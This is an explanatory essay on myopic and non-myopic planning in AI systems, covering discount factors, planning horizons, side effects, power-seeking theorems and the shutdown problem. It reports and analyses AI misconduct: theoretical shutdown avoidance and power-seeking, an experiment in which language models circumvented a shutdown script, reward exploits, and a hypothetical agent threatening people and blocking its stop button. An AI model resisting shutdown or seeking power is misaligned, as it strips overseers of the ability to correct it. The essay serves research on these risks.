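# Non-myopic planning in AI systems and whether they will care about distant consequences

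## What it means for an AI system to be non-myopic

A non-myopic AI system chooses its actions partly for their later effects, while a myopic system gives no weight to anything after a certain point. *Reduced instrumental incentives*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes myopia as planning that favours short-term consequences and neglects long-term ones. This description leaves out where the cut-off lies. Writers use "myopic" both for an agent that ignores everything past its next move and for one that plans carefully to the end of its task but ignores the day after.

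### Reward, discounting and an irrigation pump

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, a controller might run the irrigation pump on a farm. Each morning it receives a description of the soil moisture, the forecast and how far along the crop is, which is called the state. It then picks an action, such as how many hours to pump. Afterward it receives a reward, a number that might be the value of the crop's growth minus the electricity bill, and a new state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the system learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward.

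An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training scores the system before resetting it, such as one simulated growing season. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word in nearly the same sense, for one complete attempt at a task, in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on language-model agents that work through long tasks. They warn against confusing an episode with a session, which is a continuous period of contact between a user and an agent, because one episode can span several sessions.

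A goal of getting more reward must also specify the period over which rewards are added up. If the pump runs for ever, the sum of all future rewards may be infinite, so designers usually discount each reward by multiplying it by a number γ, the discount factor, once for every step of delay. The controller then maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ somewhere from 0 to 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, while all rewards count equally, however delayed, when γ = 1.

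For γ below 1, the weights add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead that carry substantial weight. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, though in both cases a little over a third of the total weight lies beyond it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement-learning agents, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both use a stricter definition, the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the weight. With geometric discounting, that is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. For ε = 5%, this gives 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99, about three times 1/(1−γ).

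Suppose the controller must decide whether to pump for an extra hour this morning. The extra hour would produce 1 more unit of crop, but it would also lower the aquifer, the groundwater under the field, and the farm would lose 20 units n days from now as a result. If we assume for now that the reward includes this loss, the controller compares a gain of 1 with a discounted loss of 20γⁿ.

At a delay of 50 days and γ = 0.9, the loss weighs 20 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.10. Pumping looks like a clear gain. At γ = 0.99 the same loss weighs about 12.1 and the controller leaves the pump off. The break-even delay solves 20γⁿ = 1, which gives n = ln 20 / ln(1/γ): about 28 days for γ = 0.9 and about 298 days for γ = 0.99. (These match the 5% horizons because a cost twenty times the benefit stops mattering once its weight falls below one twentieth.)

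So how far ahead a discounting agent cares about consequences depends only weakly on their size. If the loss were fifty times larger, at 1,000 units, the break-even delay at γ = 0.9 would rise from 28 days to about 66. The controller also keeps pumping at γ = 0.9 after the losses begin, because every morning it makes the same comparison between gaining 1 unit now and losing 20 units in 50 days. After the first 50 days, the farm gains 1 unit and loses 20 each day, even though pumping is still the correct choice by the controller's own standard.

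Raising γ can make an agent less cautious. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent stands at a fork where one branch yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. That branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5 and falls to zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The agent takes it only for middling values of γ. A very short-sighted agent puts too little weight on the 50 to choose the branch, and for a very far-sighted one the later loss cancels the gain.

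### Where the cut-off lies

In its strictest sense, "myopic" means having a discount factor of zero (γ = 0). *Reinforcement Learning for Physical Layer Communications* (2021), a text for wireless engineers, calls a policy myopic if it maximises the immediate reward and non-myopic if it takes all future actions into account. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method for reducing undesired long-range strategies, likewise equates myopic optimisation with γ = 0, or an effective horizon of one step.

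Other authors use "myopic" more loosely. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that places extra value on information with one that plans for reward alone. On two tasks that call for several observations before a decision, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, and the paper describes both as "effectively myopic" at 0.9 to 0.95. At 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on one task and 22 on the other. The lower values of γ give an effective horizon of ten to twenty steps, which was short for those tasks. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one, so whether an agent is myopic in this loose sense depends on the task.

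The end of the episode is a second cut-off. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post that collects arguments on the subject, uses the example of a stamp-collecting AI that is rewarded at the end of each day for that day's stamps. The AI may plan ahead over the whole day, but the post calls it episodically myopic if it gives no weight to anything afterward. The post treats this as the default expectation, because training never rewards anything later. If the pump controller trains on 30-day episodes, a loss on day 50 never affects its score, even with γ = 1.

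*Open Problems with Myopia*, another forum post, boils this down to a button. Pressing it gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that gives no weight to later episodes should press, so an agent that holds back is at least under suspicion of weighing something beyond the point where its score stops. (Only suspicion, since the post also describes ways in which an agent with purely short-term aims might reason itself into holding back.)

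*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the first does not guarantee the second. Farquhar and colleagues similarly point out that a model that learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) can still produce coherent paragraphs, and that an agent trained at γ = 0 can still act coherently over many steps. There are several competing arguments about whether such an agent could also acquire beyond-episode goals, which concern what happens after the scored episode. Knowing γ and the episode length tells you what training rewarded, which is evidence, though not conclusive, of what the system gives weight to.

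The remaining cut-off concerns computation. A planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that a system simulates or searches before it acts. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows in one small experiment that this horizon can limit an agent separately from its discounting. The agent could take a reward of 4 on every cycle or follow a slower course that yielded far more. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.4 or below, it always took the quick reward, for a total of 792. At 0.6 or above it collected 33,000, and at 0.5 it wavered. Even when the discount factor was high enough to favour the slower course, the agent sometimes drew up plans that followed it for five steps and then switched to quick rewards, because the planner could look only ten steps ahead and a second large reward would have fallen outside that window.

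A system that searches only a few steps ahead can still make far-sighted choices, however. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead scores the positions it reaches with a value function, a learned estimate of how the game will go from there, which can reflect moves the program never simulates. Designers may also shorten the planning horizon on purpose. In *POMRL* (2022), an agent plans with a lower discount factor than the one its designers use to judge the results. This can help when the agent has seen little data, because its model of the world is only an estimate. The best planning horizon lengthens as the agent sees more data.

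Papers use similar terms for different things. *POMRL* calls 1/(1−γ) the effective planning horizon, though it describes a discount factor rather than a depth of search. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" for a quantity in tasks without discounting, which it describes as most closely related to the number of steps a planner must look ahead. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses "time horizon" for the future moment at which someone evaluates a decision's outcomes. "Time horizon" also has a much better-known meaning unrelated to preferences.

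### Task horizon

That better-known meaning comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and tests an AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour result means the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

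This is a task horizon, a measure of difficulty. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, according to METR's FAQ, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. METR has in mind work more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

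Measured task horizons are rising quickly, but a long task horizon is only weak evidence that a system cares about distant consequences. Finishing a week-long job probably does require some understanding of how early choices affect later steps, so a long task horizon is fair evidence of foresight up to the point of completion. It is almost no evidence of whether the system cares what happens afterward. An agent could build flawless software and give no weight to what the software does once in use. A system that can manage only five-minute tasks could also have firm preferences about the next century, with little means of acting on them.

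According to Chen and colleagues, people also confuse a long horizon with a large context window and with memory that persists between sessions. A system may have both and still discount future outcomes steeply.

### Foreseeing, weighing, working out

Suppose the controller has run the pump all summer and the water table has dropped. We cannot tell from the pump's log why the controller did this, because at least three different failures would produce the same log.

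The controller may have failed to predict the drop because its model of the farm doesn't link pumping to groundwater. In that case, raising γ would not help, since γ multiplies the predicted loss, which is zero.

The system may instead have accurately forecast the drop in the aquifer but given it little or no weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss 50 steps away is multiplied by about 0.005 (0.9⁵⁰), and a loss after the end of the episode doesn't count at all. More knowledge would not have helped. Farquhar and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a myopically optimised agent might "know" how to set up an undetectable exploit of its reward but not do it, because it does not "care" about the returns from its own later actions. Their method relies on this indifference to prevent such exploits, but the same indifference would let a system deplete the aquifer.

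The last possibility is that the controller knew enough to predict the loss and would have given it weight, but did not make the prediction before acting. Its search may have looked only seven days ahead, or its policy may have been a quick reaction formed in wet years, with no forecast. A controller built on a language model could correctly explain what daily pumping does to an aquifer if someone asked, yet never work this out when deciding to pump. Deeper search or more time to deliberate might fix this, but would not change the behavior of a controller that foresaw the loss and gave it no weight.

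The boundaries between these failures are blurry, and a real system may have all of them at once. But distinguishing them clarifies what an experiment can show. A questionnaire about hypothetical choices is evidence of, at most, the weight a system says it gives to distant consequences. A test of whether a model computes later steps in advance is evidence about whether it works those consequences out. A record of an agent doing damage shows that something failed, but usually not which of these failures occurred.

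### Delayed effects and side effects

A delayed effect is a consequence that appears only some steps after the action that caused it. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and that the system's objective does not count. Either can occur without the other, though people often discuss them together. For an irrigation controller, the harvest is a delayed effect of watering but not a side effect, because it is the controller's purpose. If the pump overruns and floods a lane the same morning, the flood is a side effect with no delay. If the watering makes a neighbour's well run dry in the autumn, the dry well is both a delayed effect and a side effect.

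The calculation above included the 20 units of loss in the reward. Suppose instead that the loss falls on a village that draws on the same aquifer, while the reward counts only this farm's crop and electricity. The controller now compares 1 with γⁿ × 0. No value of γ, even γ = 1, and no improvement in forecasting would lead it to protect the aquifer. Methods for penalising side effects try to address this by including some of the uncounted change in the objective.

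In a middle case, the reward doesn't include groundwater, but the farm's own crops fail if the well runs dry. A dry well would then lower the reward by reducing the harvest, so a far-sighted controller will conserve the aquifer to protect next year's crop. But it will maintain the aquifer only at the level its own field needs, which may be well below the level the village needs.

### Why both directions worry people

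The pump example shows the danger of short-sightedness, since an agent with γ = 0.9 runs up a ruinous bill because the bill is always fifty days away. Arguments against long-sightedness come mostly from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. *Reduced instrumental incentives* suggests that an agent that considers only how best to answer the current question might lack instrumental incentives, which are reasons to acquire things such as resources or influence for later use. An agent that weighs the future has such reasons. *Non-myopia stories* raises the more specific concern that a system that gives weight to what happens after the next training update has a motive to behave well now so that training doesn't change its goals.

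Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that a myopic system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons. This seems right, and neither kind is safe by construction. *Open Problems with Myopia* is hopeful about myopic agents but concedes that an agent can pursue a bad goal myopically, and that for any sequence of actions, one can construct a myopic objective that fits it.

Both worries can arise in the same setting. Suppose the controller whose reward ignores the village can buy a second pump that costs 10 units today and brings in 1 extra unit of crop every day from tomorrow. The extra crop is worth γ/(1−γ) units, which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so the controller buys the pump only at the higher γ. Raising γ therefore drains the aquifer faster here, although the same increase saved it when the reward counted the loss.

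## What formal theory says about horizon and incentives

On the imagined farm, a higher γ led the agent to save the aquifer under one reward and drain it under another. Theorists have looked for more general results about what an ideal agent does as its horizon grows. Most use a Markov decision process (MDP), which models the world as a set of states and actions where the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. They usually assume that the agent always picks the best action by its own reward. Real systems rarely manage that, so the assumptions behind each result matter about as much as its conclusion.

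### Looking a few steps ahead while weighing more

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a planner that, like a chess program, searches a few steps ahead and then scores the positions it reaches. Its job is to steer an agent around obstacles. When the agent's learned policy proposes a move that might lead to a crash, the planner searches n steps ahead for a safe alternative. It chooses the sequence of actions with the highest value of

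r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The terms up to rₙ₋₁ are the discounted rewards inside the search. Q is a learned estimate of all the discounted reward that follows from taking action aₙ in state sₙ. In one illustration, two routes around an obstacle earn about the same reward within the search, but the right-hand route has a puddle beyond the last simulated step that would reduce the agent's reward. The planner goes left because Q is lower on the right.

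Q can account for most of an agent's estimated return. If an agent with γ = 0.99 receives 1 unit of reward at every step forever, its discounted total is 100. A five-step search accounts for 4.9 of those units, and Q accounts for the other 95.1. The depth n determines how many steps the agent works out before acting, while γ and Q determine how much the later rewards count.

Training usually builds such an estimate by bootstrapping. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. A loss at the end of a long chain first lowers the estimate one step before it, then two steps before, and so on back to the start. After enough repetitions, the agent avoids the start of the chain without having to simulate the end.

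This works only for consequences that affected the reward during training. Q does not reflect any others, however high γ is. Q may also be wrong. An error of ε in Q shifts an n-step plan's score by γⁿε, so deeper search makes the planner less dependent on the estimate. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the gap between their planner's recovery and the best possible recovery shrinks exponentially as n grows.

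### Why a competent designer might choose short sight

As *POMRL* illustrated, an agent with little data can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designers use to evaluate it. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why, using γ_eval for the designers' factor and γ for the agent's.

The proposed explanation is overfitting, which means tailoring a policy to accidents in the data. For fixed states, actions and rewards, the discount factor γ determines which policies could be optimal under some pattern of transitions between states. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy (barring ties), because the agent takes the largest immediate reward in every state. The set can only grow as γ rises. For γ close enough to 1, a world with 10 states and 2 actions has at least 256 such policies out of 1,024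 possible ones. A far-sighted planner can therefore be misled by a faulty model in many more ways.

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the planning loss, the value an agent gives up by following its own plan instead of the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

R_max(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) · √[ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of candidate policies at that γ, and n is now the number of observations of each action in each state. The bound assumes that rewards are non-negative and that the agent knows them exactly.

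The first term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon than the one used for evaluation, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and shrinks as data accumulates. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 2/(1 − γ)² by a hundred, and the larger set of policies increases the second term further. The bound is far too loose to identify the best γ, but it suggests that the best value is often intermediate and increases with more data.

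Experiments support this. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds and judged every policy at γ_eval = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The agents learned from 5 to 50 short runs of experience. On average, the best planning γ lay between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps. The best γ rose with the number of runs.

The same pattern appeared with search depth in a larger task whose episodes lasted hundreds of steps. The planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate depth, within a range of 20 steps, earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

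A short planning horizon may show only that the designers distrusted the system's forecasts. They can also trust the forecasts more in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates near that state.

This reason for planning over a short horizon weakens as models of the world improve. With an accurate model, a shorter horizon can reduce the value of a plan but never increase it, though it still saves computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of the rewards and transitions that keep this loss small. Better models should therefore lead designers to choose longer horizons in some tasks and make little difference in others.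 In both cases, designers choose the horizon based on the score, so a harm that the score leaves out doesn't affect the choice.

### Power-seeking and a discount factor near 1

Researchers have long suspected that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea, known as instrumental convergence, and its results depend heavily on the discount factor.

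A stripped-down version of their setting has an agent at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down and stays in that state for ever. If it goes right, it spends one step in a corridor and then picks one of two rooms to stay in for ever. Draw a reward for each of these four states at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. Going right is better when

(1 − γ) × corridor + γ × better room > shutdown

The average reward is 1/2 for the corridor and 2/3 for the better of two rooms. Because the shutdown reward is uniform, the probability that right wins equals the average of the left-hand side, 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, so half of reward functions favour going right. As γ approaches 1, the share approaches two-thirds. With 99 rooms instead of two, it is 94% at γ = 0.9 and approaches 99% as γ approaches 1. More reward functions favour going right because it gives the agent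 more places to end up than shutdown does, even though nothing in the setup makes the agent want to survive.

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds for any reward function, without the convenient assumption of uniform draws. They take a reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and ask what is optimal under most of the shuffles. The horizon matters more here. There are 12 ways to assign the rewards 0, 0.95, 1 and 1 to shutdown, the corridor and the two rooms. At γ = 0.9, shutting down is best in 7 of them, mostly because reaching a room uses up a step in the corridor. That step makes no difference to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. For that agent, going right is strictly better in 6 arrangements, shutdown is strictly better in 2, and the other 4 are ties.

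Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first holds at every γ but requires a strict symmetry, in which the branch with more options contains an exact copy of the other branch. The fork above lacks this symmetry because of the corridor. The second requires a much looser symmetry, which many environments have, but covers only the limiting case γ = 1. They use it to show that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to states make staying alive the better choice, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leads to thousands of other possibilities.

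Turner and colleagues also define power as, roughly, the average over many reward functions of the best result an agent could get from a state. With uniformly distributed rewards, shutdown scores 1/2 and a state that offers a choice of two permanent end states scores 2/3. This measure changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would take such actions and accumulate resources at others' expense, and they give an example of an environment in which gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

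The same mathematics can favour caution, though only about the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent moving through a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, because a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options.

One objection is that developers don't draw rewards at random and training doesn't produce optimal policies. Turner and colleagues accept much of this, noting that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that a change of parameters can redirect towards different outcomes. This answers the objection about optimality, but it doesn't establish which parameters training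 will pick, and what is true of most possible settings may not be true of the one developers end up with.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close that gap in 2023 by considering only reward functions that fit the agent's training. Thorstad (2026) reconstructs their argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent reaches a state it never met in training and can either shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. For any learned reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that fits the training data equally well, because neither state appeared there. If γ is high enough, the new function favours staying on.

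The argument then assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, which Thorstad finds implausible. Under that assumption, a system that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing an albino snake. Current systems do generalise, though imperfectly. The criticism seems right, and it undermines the claim that shutdown avoidance is the default outcome of training, but it leaves open how a given system will extend what it learned about shutdown to a new case.

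### The price a patient agent will pay

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reasons from an agent's preferences rather than a reward function. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. The first shows that, under six conditions on an agent's preferences and foresight, an agent that prefers the button pressed or prefers it unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

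Thornley's Third Theorem introduces patience. His example is an agent that discovers facts, and he writes its possible futures as lists. In ⟨6, 2, 5⟩, it discovers six facts at the first step, two at the second and five at the third. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, someone presses the shutdown button at the third step. He calls an agent minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept less now in exchange for enough more later, and would refuse slightly more now if that meant sufficiently less later. For example, it might prefer ⟨5, 2, 8⟩ to ⟨6, 2, 5⟩, and ⟨6, 2, 5⟩ to ⟨7, 2, 2⟩.

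The next comparison is between ⟨6, 2, 5⟩ and ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩. If the agent prefers ⟨6, 2, 5⟩, it also prefers ⟨5, 2, 8⟩ to ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, so it will give up a fact at the first step to avoid shutdown at the third. If it prefers ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, it also prefers that to ⟨7, 2, 2⟩, so it will give up a fact to have the button pressed. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. The proof does not establish whether the agent would choose ⟨5, 2, 5⟩ over ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, where survival brings no extra facts, so the theorem covers only some cases.

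The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), complete (for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them) and unaffected by what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between futures with the same results at each step and the same shutdown time.

Thornley adds that the more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ earns 1 unit at every step, counts shutdown as zero from then on, and expects someone to press the shutdown button in ten steps. Preventing the press is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) units to it today, or about 3.5 units at γ = 0.9 and about 90 at γ = 0.99.

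The theorem would not apply to a completely impatient agent, but Thornley doubts that such an agent would be useful. A time step lasts only as long as one action, so an agent that cared about nothing past the next step would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

His preferred solution is to give up completeness. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026) that builds on this idea by training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and a button on the grid could delay the end of the game. Training rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently in the time they had and for making each possible game length equally likely. The agents scored close to the maximum on both. Such an agent can plan patiently for the fifth step of a five-step game without caring whether the game lasts five steps or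 two.

This training has a drawback. Thorstad points out that in a two-step game that the button extends to five steps, the trained agent still ends up with the short game half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments don't settle that.

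### An agent that stops looking after N steps

The short-time-horizon agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) takes a blunter approach. It keeps acting indefinitely, but it chooses each action by planning in an imagined world that ends after N steps. Unlike the planner of Banerjee and colleagues, it adds no estimate of what comes afterward, so it is myopic about everything past step N. The cut-off moves forward by one step each time the agent acts.

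Holtman claims three benefits from limiting an agent's planning to N steps ahead. The agent will never start a project that produces reward only after more than N steps, which makes its behaviour easier to oversee. Mistakes in how the reward function values the far future have no immediate effect on safety. And in an outright conflict, people could exploit the agent's inability to plan beyond N steps.

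All three depend on how much an agent can do in N steps. At ten actions a second, 1,000 steps take under two minutes, while at one action a day they take nearly three years. A more capable agent will also get more done in the same number of steps, so a horizon that was safe for one system may be too long for its successor.

Within the horizon, the agent has the usual incentives. Holtman describes how an agent rewarded for making paperclips might threaten people to make them help, and might first block access to its stop button so that the threats work better. His example is about a different design, with a stop button and no short horizon, but a short horizon would not prevent this behavior if the whole scheme fit within N steps.

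An agent can also accumulate resources without any long-term plan. Suppose it plans over N = 5 steps and can spend 1 unit at each step on a machine that returns half a unit at every later step. Each machine returns 2 units within the window, so the agent always buys. After 1,000 steps it owns 1,000 machines, although none of its plans covered more than five steps. The agent gives no weight to harms that arrive beyond the N-step window, even when its reward would count them on arrival.

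The restriction is also easy to undo by accident. To improve performance, a developer might add a learned value estimate at step N, which is standard practice, and the agent would again give weight to the whole future. A reward based on something forward-looking, such as a company's share price, might have a similar effect, since today's price depends on what investors expect in later years.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

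Thornley treats his theorems as a list of conditions to check. Designers can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of these conditions. This use of the theorems is modest and sound because it requires no view about which agents training is likely to produce.

Using the theorems to predict what a trained system will do requires evidence that the system meets their conditions, and Thorstad argues that it may well not. Thornley's First Theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad contrasts this with his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that places some value on people's wishes could prefer to keep running and still stop on request. The request also gives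 the agent information, since people who urgently want a system off probably have a reason. An agent that ignored all this would have to be badly mistaken about what people want or largely indifferent to it, and the theorem isn't evidence of either.

Another gap is that γ describes how the agent weighs the future in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but describes only what the process rewards in a training run. A language model given a task in plain words may have no single discount factor.

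Shutdown resistance doesn't require a long horizon. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. They stood to gain only the chance to finish a short list of problems, so caring about the next few steps would have been enough. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. In follow-up tests by researchers at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions about how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Clearer instructions probably wouldn't have overcome a strong and settled preference for a longer future so easily, so confusion about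 the instructions is a likelier explanation for much of the resistance in the original experiment.

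## Reasons to doubt that a capable system will attend to distant or small effects

The theorems above concern agents that already weigh the later results of their actions. Several writers doubt that capable AI systems will do this, or that they will attend to effects too small to matter to the task. Most of these arguments date from 2022 and mainly address whether AI systems would try to seize power. They also bear on side effects, though often in the opposite direction, because a system that ignores the next decade has less reason to seek power but also less reason to avoid damaging the groundwater.

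### Unpredictability and the returns to skill

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, argue that AI systems will have their biggest advantage over people in short-term work. Their short-term goals include winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, since it requires planning over years and around many other people. Their first argument runs as follows:

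1. In complex real situations, uncertainty grows the further ahead anyone tries to predict.
2. Past some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
3. So superior skill at processing information brings a smaller and smaller advantage as the horizon grows.

In weather forecasting, for example, heavy computation improves forecasts for days to weeks ahead, but beyond that complex models no longer outperform simple ones. As a rough illustration, suppose each day's departure from the average temperature is 0.9 times the previous day's, plus a random shock. A forecaster who knows today's weather perfectly can explain 81% of the variation one day ahead, 12% ten days ahead and 0.2% thirty days ahead. Greater intelligence can't improve these figures, because the remaining variation depends on shocks that haven't happened yet.

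Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that many important quantities don't drift back to an average. Wealth and technology, for example, have kept growing for a long time. If one firm grows 1% faster than its rival every month, its relative size increases 2.7-fold in 100 months, and nobody has to forecast the months in between. She also argued that slow and fast processes affect one another, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do now. In a reply collected in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Barak separates a predictable part of the future, which a fairly simple rule captures best, from a chaotic part that is just noise over the long run. He adds that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise.

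These positions disagree less than they seem to. Barak's point counts against elaborate plans with many branches, but steadily accumulating money or computing power doesn't require such a plan. Many delayed side effects are also easy to predict, such as how far daily pumping will lower an aquifer, which takes only simple arithmetic. Unpredictability is therefore a poor reason to expect a capable system to miss that kind of harm, though it is a better reason when the harm depends on how markets or voters react.

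### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman illustrate their view with two ways of running a company. In the "AI advisor" version, a human leader asks an AI to simulate decisions and suggest some. The AI has to explain how each suggestion improves a measure that people understand. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the "AI CEO" version, the AI picks a long-term strategy that has no short explanation, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that depend on a huge tree of possible replies. The company benefits only if it keeps following the strategy, so its owners have to trust the AI blindly.

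They think that boards are unlikely to grant this trust and that the real world is too chaotic for such strategies to work. This matters for their larger argument that people would lose control only if, in several key domains, all the powerful AIs had long-term goals. Otherwise people could use short-term AIs to keep up with, monitor and defend against the long-term ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point about tools. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 who had image generators.

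One of their supporting claims is that engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system. Edelman has since retreated from this, agreeing with a critic on LessWrong (where he posts as benedelman) that such extraction is more likely than not to be extremely hard.

Kosoy replies that the goals people would give to short-term AIs are difficult to specify, even one like "prevent hacking". A formal proof that software is secure depends on a model of the hardware, and an attacker may exploit a flaw that the model leaves out. Goals outside software are usually even harder to specify. So a short-term AI could meet every target its user sets and still cause harm that those targets don't cover.

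Edelman's answer to such worries is that he expects a business using a misaligned AI to suffer for it, as it would for shoddy accounting, and therefore to take precautions. He conceded that the critic's argument would be convincing if outsiders bore nearly all the harm, as they do with carbon emissions. Many side effects do fall on outsiders, such as the village with the dry well, which is not the controller's customer.

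Short-term and long-term systems are also hard to separate. One reader proposed an AI that is rewarded immediately for producing a plan with high *predicted* long-term profit. Edelman called this an interesting middle ground, closer to a long-term agent. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes something similar for a model that cares only about results that can be verified soon after it answers. Such a model has little reason to try when it is asked in January about an event several years away. The developer instead asks what it will predict in February, rewards it then according to the new prediction, and repeats this until the outcome is known.

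This resembles the bootstrapping described earlier, where each estimate is adjusted toward the next one. If it works, a model that gives no weight to distant outcomes can still supply useful forecasts of them. That supports Barak and Edelman's view that people could get long-range help from short-term systems. A company could also use those forecasts to make its decisions, and end up with a system that plans for the long term even though its component models don't.

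### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance examinations as evidence that long-range work rewards intelligence less. Men who ran companies with 250 or more employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. Doctors averaged 1.2 and economists 1, yet the chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, roughly three standard deviations above the mean.

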